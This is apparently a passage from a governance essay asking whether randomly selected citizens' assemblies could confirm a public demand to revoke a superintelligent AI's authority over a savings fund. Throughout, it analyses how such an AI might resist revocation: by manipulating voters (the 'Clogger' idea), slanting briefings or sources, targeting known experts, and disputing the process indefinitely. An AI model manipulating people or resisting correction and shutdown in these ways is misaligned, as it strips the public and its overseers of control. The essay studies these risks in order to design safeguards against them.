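If a superintelligence can corrupt an assembly despite all these defences, it can presumably also corrupt a referendum, a court or a committee of experts. The blog post reproduces part of an article in which the political scientist Archon Fung and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig imagine Clogger, a machine that manipulates millions of voters individually to win an election for whoever uses it. A referendum on revocation would be vulnerable to the same manipulation. On this view, the weaknesses of assemblies don't justify preferring another test, and no test is worth holding.

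The objection is right about an AI that can change anybody's beliefs without leaving a trace. A society that had given authority to such a system would have no reliable way to find out whether its members wanted the authority back. But the objection doesn't hold for an AI that is only much better than people at persuasion and planning. Such an AI might be able to slant a booklet but not to predict a lottery or bribe 99 strangers without one of them telling someone. Its chance of success would depend on how many separate things it had to corrupt, how early it had to start and how likely somebody was to notice.

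By these standards, asking the AI what people would want on reflection is the worst test, because the party with the most at stake produces the answer. A committee of experts is somewhat better, but the AI would know its members' names and could study them for years. The count in a paper-ballot referendum is very hard to falsify, but nobody can supervise what voters read beforehand. In an assembly, organisers can supervise much of what members see, and nobody knows who the members will be until the draw. After the draw, however, the AI would have only about a hundred people to influence.

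One reader of the blog post similarly favors assemblies because their members can examine evidence and discuss it face to face. Another replies that somebody still decides what counts as evidence. Both are right, but the second point applies at least as strongly to a referendum, where nobody has to present the other side's evidence.

A society could require both an assembly and, some months later, a referendum on the assembly's exact text. The AI would then have to mislead both a supervised random group and a whole unsupervised electorate, unless it could keep its authority by blocking revocation at either stage. In that case, the referendum would give it another chance to block revocation.

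## Whether an assembly could confirm a revocation

No published proposal appears to use a mini-public to test whether a society really wants to take authority back from an AI. The closest proposals either have an AI predict what people would want on reflection or let randomly chosen citizens set rules for AI companies. None covers a case like the fund, so applying their ideas to it extends them beyond their original scope.

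### Predicting what people would want

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the oldest of these proposals, suggested that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. The superintelligence would work this out itself rather than ask people. In the paper's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he wants a diamond and thinks it is inside. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A follows his instructions without giving him what he wants.

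In a harder example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. An AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he invented this reason and that his real motive is hatred of Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing. He hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and the AI predicts that this hope will grow stronger over the years. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of what Fred really wants.

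An AI with this ability could distinguish Ruth from Daniel, because it would see when each of them had come to care less about later generations. But it would still need a reason to side with Ruth's earlier values. Fred supplies such a reason because he disapproves of killing from hatred, whereas Ruth may see nothing wrong with her present priorities. Yudkowsky's later summary on the forum LessWrong, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, adds better self-control to the imagined conditions. That would count against Ruth's present priorities only if her change of mind was a failure of self-control, which is the point in dispute. He recommends the method only to people extremely confident they can align an AI with complicated goals, and a society trying to revoke an AI's authority may well have lost that confidence.

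As a precaution, Yudkowsky's AI would need less agreement among people's extrapolated wishes to prevent something than to bring it about. If those wishes were too chaotic to predict, it would leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down. By this standard, an AI that couldn't tell whether the public really wanted revocation should not treat that uncertainty as permission to carry on.

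In *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values*, Jan Leike (2023) proposed a version that people could build in the medium term, with language models simulating the public's deliberation. He meant it for value questions that AI systems already face, such as whether to refuse to tell a racist joke, and for harder ones to come, such as which research to pursue. Simulation has an advantage there because nobody could convene an assembly for each question, but it has much less of one for revocation, which might come up once in a decade. A model trained on earlier deliberations might also miss what people had since learned from living under the AI.

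*Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues that language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions, although they could help people find information and hold their leaders to account. Ending a government mandate is among the most formal of those decisions, but organisers could still use a simulation to look for missing arguments or ambiguous wording before the real members met.

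### Letting citizens make decisions about AI

Other proposals rely on real people. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* describes public consultations the group ran with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2023. Landemore (2023), writing with Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang, called for citizens around the world to deliberate on how to govern AI. *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) makes a similar case. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI spent September 2026 designing a toolkit for community assemblies on AI.

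*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) makes the most ambitious recent proposal, a global citizens' assembly on the speed of AI development. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that the industry should pace its progress. Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang argue that the companies can't simply agree to this, and neither can the American and Chinese governments. They compare the problem to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but any one of them can catch a hare alone. They would all rather share the stag, but a hunter who doubts the others will go after a hare. The hunters therefore need assurance more than coercion, and for that they need a way to check on one another and a witness they all trust. Evaluators whom the companies engage, and who apply the companies' own risk thresholds, can't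 reassure a rival, so Landemore and Tang want the assembly to be independent of both the companies and national governments.

A dispute over revocation also lacks a trusted witness. People who support the AI distrust an angry majority, and the majority distrusts the AI. An assembly might be the only source both would listen to. It can tell them what informed citizens think, but it can't give them a shared goal. The hunters in a stag hunt all want the stag, whereas some voters want the AI to keep its authority and others want to end it.

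A month earlier, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* had set out a plan for when time is short. Chatbots that already reach around a billion people would ask them what they want from AI, and models would turn the answers into a draft constitution within months. People would then test the draft by deliberating online. If time allowed, national assemblies and a final global one could amend or replace it. Landemore admits that the models are not neutral. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 of them with surveys from 88 countries and found that their answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's. For revocation, the fast first stage would be the worst place to start, because the AI whose authority was in question might be collecting and summarising the answers.

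The finished constitution would have no legal force. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court can enforce the Declaration, but governments that ignore it damage their reputations.

Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes giving citizens more leverage. After a three-month briefing, a randomly selected council of 100 Americans would serve for two years and choose three "constitutions", documents that set out how an AI model should behave. Candidates could come from companies, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. Companies could ignore the council, but would lose access to federal contracts that required one of its constitutions. The next council could keep, amend or replace the three. In *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* (2026), an interview with Tang, Frazier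 adds that polls indicate only broadly how the public would judge different proposals for regulating AI.

The regular renewal would suit an AI's mandate, because the public could reconsider without first having to organise a revolt. Other parts of the plan would suit it badly. Experts from government and industry would write the briefing, and members who serve for two years are exposed to influence for much longer than those who meet for a few weekends. The plan also gets its leverage from companies' need for customers, and a superintelligence that already held public authority might not need any.

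### Which parts of the question suit an assembly

*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) separates four jobs that people might give an assembly. An assembly is well suited to stating what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. It is badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed and specialist knowledge. It is too slow to choose a response in an emergency, but it can set limits in advance on what officials may do.

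A demand for revocation could involve all four. Suppose voters learn that the fund's published accounts don't match its bank records. Engineers and auditors would have to find out whether the AI falsified the accounts. Officials might have to cut off the AI's access that night, under a rule from an earlier assembly that lets them suspend it for 30 days. A new assembly could then judge whether the AI had kept to its mandate and whether people still wanted a guardian at all.

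The assembly's review depends on the auditors' diagnosis. If nobody can understand what the AI did, 99 citizens can't judge whether it was legitimate. Tony Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, thinks this would be normal under a superintelligence. He argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and the people they rule have roughly similar minds. Members of parliament may not follow a central bank's models, for example, but they can see whether inflation is on target and question or replace the governor. If one of these checks is weak, the others still work.

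Rost argues that the checks on a superintelligence would fail together because they all depend on people's ability to judge the AI independently. People would need that ability to understand its reasons and so accept its authority as legitimate, to evaluate its work and hold it to account, and to recognise its abuses and contest them. He distinguishes reasoning that people can't yet inspect, which better tools might reveal, from reasoning that no human could follow even with full access, and only the second would make the failure permanent.

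An assembly would not restore the missing ability, because its members have ordinary human minds. How much this matters depends on the grounds for revocation. Members might be unable to check a claim about performance, such as "The AI has managed the fund badly." But they can say "We no longer want to live under a guardian" without understanding the AI at all, because that is a claim about what people want. They would still need some idea of what would happen to the fund afterwards, so even this judgement depends partly on the experts.

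### Temptation that survives deliberation

The most direct objection is that an assembly of people like Ruth, who deliberate well and still want the money, would confirm the raid that the mandate was supposed to prevent.

Organisers could separate the authority from the money by asking members about a revocation that hands the fund to an elected board but forbids any extra withdrawals for ten years. This version offers almost nothing to Ruth, who wants 4,000 during this recession, but it gives a voter who objects to living under an AI most of what he wants. If 60% of members favour revocation with immediate payments and 56% still favour it with the money frozen, temptation explains little of the support. If support drops to 30%, temptation may explain half of the original support.

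The drop could have other causes, though. Daniel wants to spend the money because he thinks later generations will be richer, so a ten-year freeze would disappoint him too. Some members might doubt that a future parliament would keep to the freeze, and Ruth might then vote for the freeze as a first step towards getting the money. The society would also need a court, or someone else other than the AI, to enforce the freeze. Otherwise the AI would keep the power that voters had just withdrawn.

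Still, the separation makes a false confirmation less serious, because a society that wrongly ends the AI's authority but keeps its savings can appoint the AI again.

### Who chooses the test and judges the result

Somebody also has to decide whether an assembly is the right test and whether the organisers ran it properly. If the AI decides, it is judging its own case. If the present majority decides, the voters whose judgement is in doubt control the test. If a court rules on the assembly's fairness, people can ask who checked the evidence given to the court.

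Rost describes a similar regress for an AI that bases its claim to authority on its results. People need to evaluate those results independently, which requires good measures, and perhaps only the AI can tell whether the measures are good.

Elections and courts face the same regress, and they work anyway because people eventually stop asking, partly because they can check enough for themselves. Rost's framework suggests a better reply, since it says that using an override must not require abilities beyond those of the body that uses it. A public lottery and a count of paper ballots meet this requirement because anybody can watch them, but a ruling on whether a 70-page briefing gave a fair picture of the fund may not.

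The judge could therefore rule only on a few plain matters, such as whether the draw was public, whether members voted on the published text and whether the count was right. A serious complaint about the briefing would lead to a second assembly, with a briefing by different authors, and would not count as a win for the AI. This removes the AI's incentive to dispute the process indefinitely in order to keep its authority, though it does not make the briefing honest.

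A verdict also needs someone able to carry it out. Rost considers why a superintelligence would accept a shutdown rather than resist it. It might value the constraint, but ensuring that it does is the unsolved problem of alignment. Its builders might have made resistance impossible, but nobody has shown how to do that at that level of ability. It might be too weak to resist, but then it would not be the superintelligence in question. Rost also leaves open the possibility that the AI might conclude for itself that it governs better when people trust it. His historical comparison is the Roman dictator, an official who held emergency powers for at most six months. Cincinnatus took the post in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis and resigned after sixteen days. He lived among people who expected him to step down and could punish him if he didn't.

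An assembly is a useful test if the AI would obey a genuine revocation but has instructions to refuse an impulsive one, as the original voters specified in the mandate. It can't help if the AI would resist any revocation, and it isn't needed if the AI would yield to any majority.

### Why people outside the room should accept the verdict

The political philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that if mini-publics have the power to decide, everyone else must defer to them blindly, because people outside did not hear the evidence or take part in the discussion. Random selection makes the members resemble the public at the start, but they resemble it less as they learn and change their minds. She would rather use mini-publics to stimulate debate among the whole public than to settle questions on its behalf.

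The assembly's verdict determines how much this matters for revocation. In the example, 60% of voters want the authority back. If the assembly agrees, those voters defer to no one, and the other 40% have already lost the vote. If it disagrees, millions of people have to give up something they voted for because a few dozen strangers thought differently.

A confirmation could therefore end the AI's authority, while a rejection would only delay the decision so that the members could publish their reasons and the public could debate them. After six months, the public would vote again, and a second majority for revocation would be final. Nobody would then have to obey the assembly for long, and it would have a chance to persuade voters, which is close to the role that Lafont prefers.

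This arrangement protects a society against haste much better than against temptation. The recession might last two years, and Ruth can wait six months. A longer delay would stop more raids, but it would also keep people longer under an authority they had carefully considered and rejected. The society would have to choose the length of the delay when it wrote the mandate.

### Whether people should have to prove anything

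Perhaps a free people should not have to show that its wishes are genuine before it can withdraw authority from a superintelligence. Rost draws here on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are dominated when someone has an uncontrolled power to interfere in their lives, even if that person is benevolent and never uses it. On this view, a society that has to pass a test is unfree even if it passes every time. A parliament can change a central bank's mandate without proving that its motives are pure. Even if the AI knows better, superior knowledge doesn't give anyone a right to rule. The philosopher David Estlund calls the assumption that it does the "expert/boss fallacy".

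Yudkowsky takes much the same view of how people should treat one another. If Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". People shouldn't trust a politician who claims to know Fred's real wishes better than Fred does. But Yudkowsky makes an exception for genies. Suppose a genie explains to Fred that his wish is dangerous, Fred tells it to stop talking back, and the genie grants the wish. Yudkowsky would not call that helping Fred.

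A demand for revocation can resemble either case. Taking authority away from an AI is like dismissing the politician, so Fred's word ought to be enough. Ordering the AI to pay out the whole fund tomorrow is more like commanding the genie, because it would have a large, permanent effect that people may not have understood. This is another reason to vote on the authority and the money separately and to set a stricter test for the money.

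Defenders of a test can reply that people asked for it. Many constitutions require a supermajority or a delay before they can be amended, and most citizens don't feel that this makes them unfree. But the kind of requirement matters, because anybody can hear the evidence and wait six months, whereas a rule that voters must have the right motives leaves the decision to whoever examines those motives. An assembly is easier to defend as the first kind of requirement, which makes sure that a society has thought before it acts, but it is then no longer presented as a way to detect temptation.

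People who were children when the mandate passed never asked for a test, and in time they will be the majority. Rost's definition of a bounded superintelligent authority includes regular reauthorisation, which would help. If the mandate expired every ten years unless voters renewed it, its supporters would have to make the case for keeping it. But if the renewal vote fell in a recession, voters could open the fund by not renewing the mandate. To prevent this, a separate law could keep the money locked even if the AI's authority lapsed.

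Fairness also suggests using the same test for granting authority and for revoking it. If a simple majority could grant the authority without an assembly, it is hard to see why revoking it should require one. An impulsive grant of power to a superintelligence could do more harm than an impulsive revocation, because an AI that gains authority may be able to stop people from correcting the mistake.

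### Three assemblies instead of one

If a society does decide to hold a test, it can reduce the part that chance plays in the result. In the earlier example, where 45% of the public would favour revocation on due consideration, a random assembly of 99 still shows a majority for it about 16% of the time. The society could hold three separate assemblies and accept the revocation only if at least two have a majority for it. The risk of a false confirmation is then

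3 × 0.16² × 0.84 + 0.16³ ≈ 0.07,

or about 7%. The calculation works the same way if true support is 55%, where the error would be a false rejection.

This works only if all three assemblies answer the same question. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* also proposes parallel citizens' juries to oversee advanced AI, but gives each a different part of the subject, such as safety or the economic transition, and adds a "meta-jury" to resolve conflicts. Members could study their own part in more depth, but only one sample would consider each part, so nothing would correct an unlucky draw.

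If the AI has slanted a source that every assembly uses, adding assemblies can make the wrong result more likely, because together they measure the manipulated opinion more accurately. Suppose that 55% of the public would favour revocation after due consideration, but the slanted source lowers support among members to 48%. One assembly then fails to produce a majority for revocation about 65% of the time, while at least two out of three fail about 72% of the time.

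### How much a verdict should change people's minds

Even without manipulation, a confirmation does not prove that a demand for revocation is genuine. How much it should count depends on how often the assembly confirms genuine demands and how often it confirms impulsive ones. Suppose that, of 200 demands, 100 are genuine and 100 are impulsive, and that the assembly confirms 90 of the genuine ones and 30 of the impulsive ones. Then 90 of its 120 confirmations, or 75%, are right. It rejects 10 genuine demands and 70 impulsive ones, so a rejected demand still has a 12.5% chance of being genuine.

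Now suppose the AI persuades or misleads enough members to cut the confirmation rate for genuine demands from 90% to 60%:

| Assembly confirms | Chance the demand is genuine, if confirmed | Chance the demand is genuine, if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of genuine demands, 30% of impulsive ones | 75% | 12.5% |
| 60% of genuine demands, 30% of impulsive ones | 67% | 36% |

The manipulation weakens rejections as evidence far more than confirmations. An AI that opposed every revocation would probably make impulsive demands harder to confirm as well. If the share of impulsive demands confirmed fell from 30% to 20%, a confirmed demand would again have a 75% chance of being genuine, while a rejected one would have a 33% chance. A confirmation reached despite the AI's efforts therefore remains good evidence, but a rejection could reflect either the members' judgement or the AI's influence over them.

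How a society should respond to a rejection also depends on how bad it considers each error. In the first row of the table, rejected demands include seven impulsive ones for every genuine one, so accepting the rejection makes sense unless a false rejection would be more than seven times as bad as a false confirmation. In the second row, rejected demands include 70 impulsive ones and 40 genuine ones, so the threshold drops to 1.75. People who think an unwanted superintelligence is twice as bad as a depleted fund should then go ahead with the revocation despite the assembly's rejection.

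If most tempted people pass through deliberation unchanged, as Ruth does, the assembly might confirm 70% of impulsive demands instead of 30%. Even without manipulation, a confirmed demand would then have only a 56% chance of being genuine, little better than the even odds at the start. A second assembly would not help much, because Ruth would give it the same answer.

Nobody knows what these rates are. The experiments suggested earlier, with a deliberately created temptation and a secretly slanted moderator, could provide rough estimates for small stakes and present-day AI. Researchers could only guess at the effect of a superintelligence, and the superintelligence itself might be the only system able to guess well.
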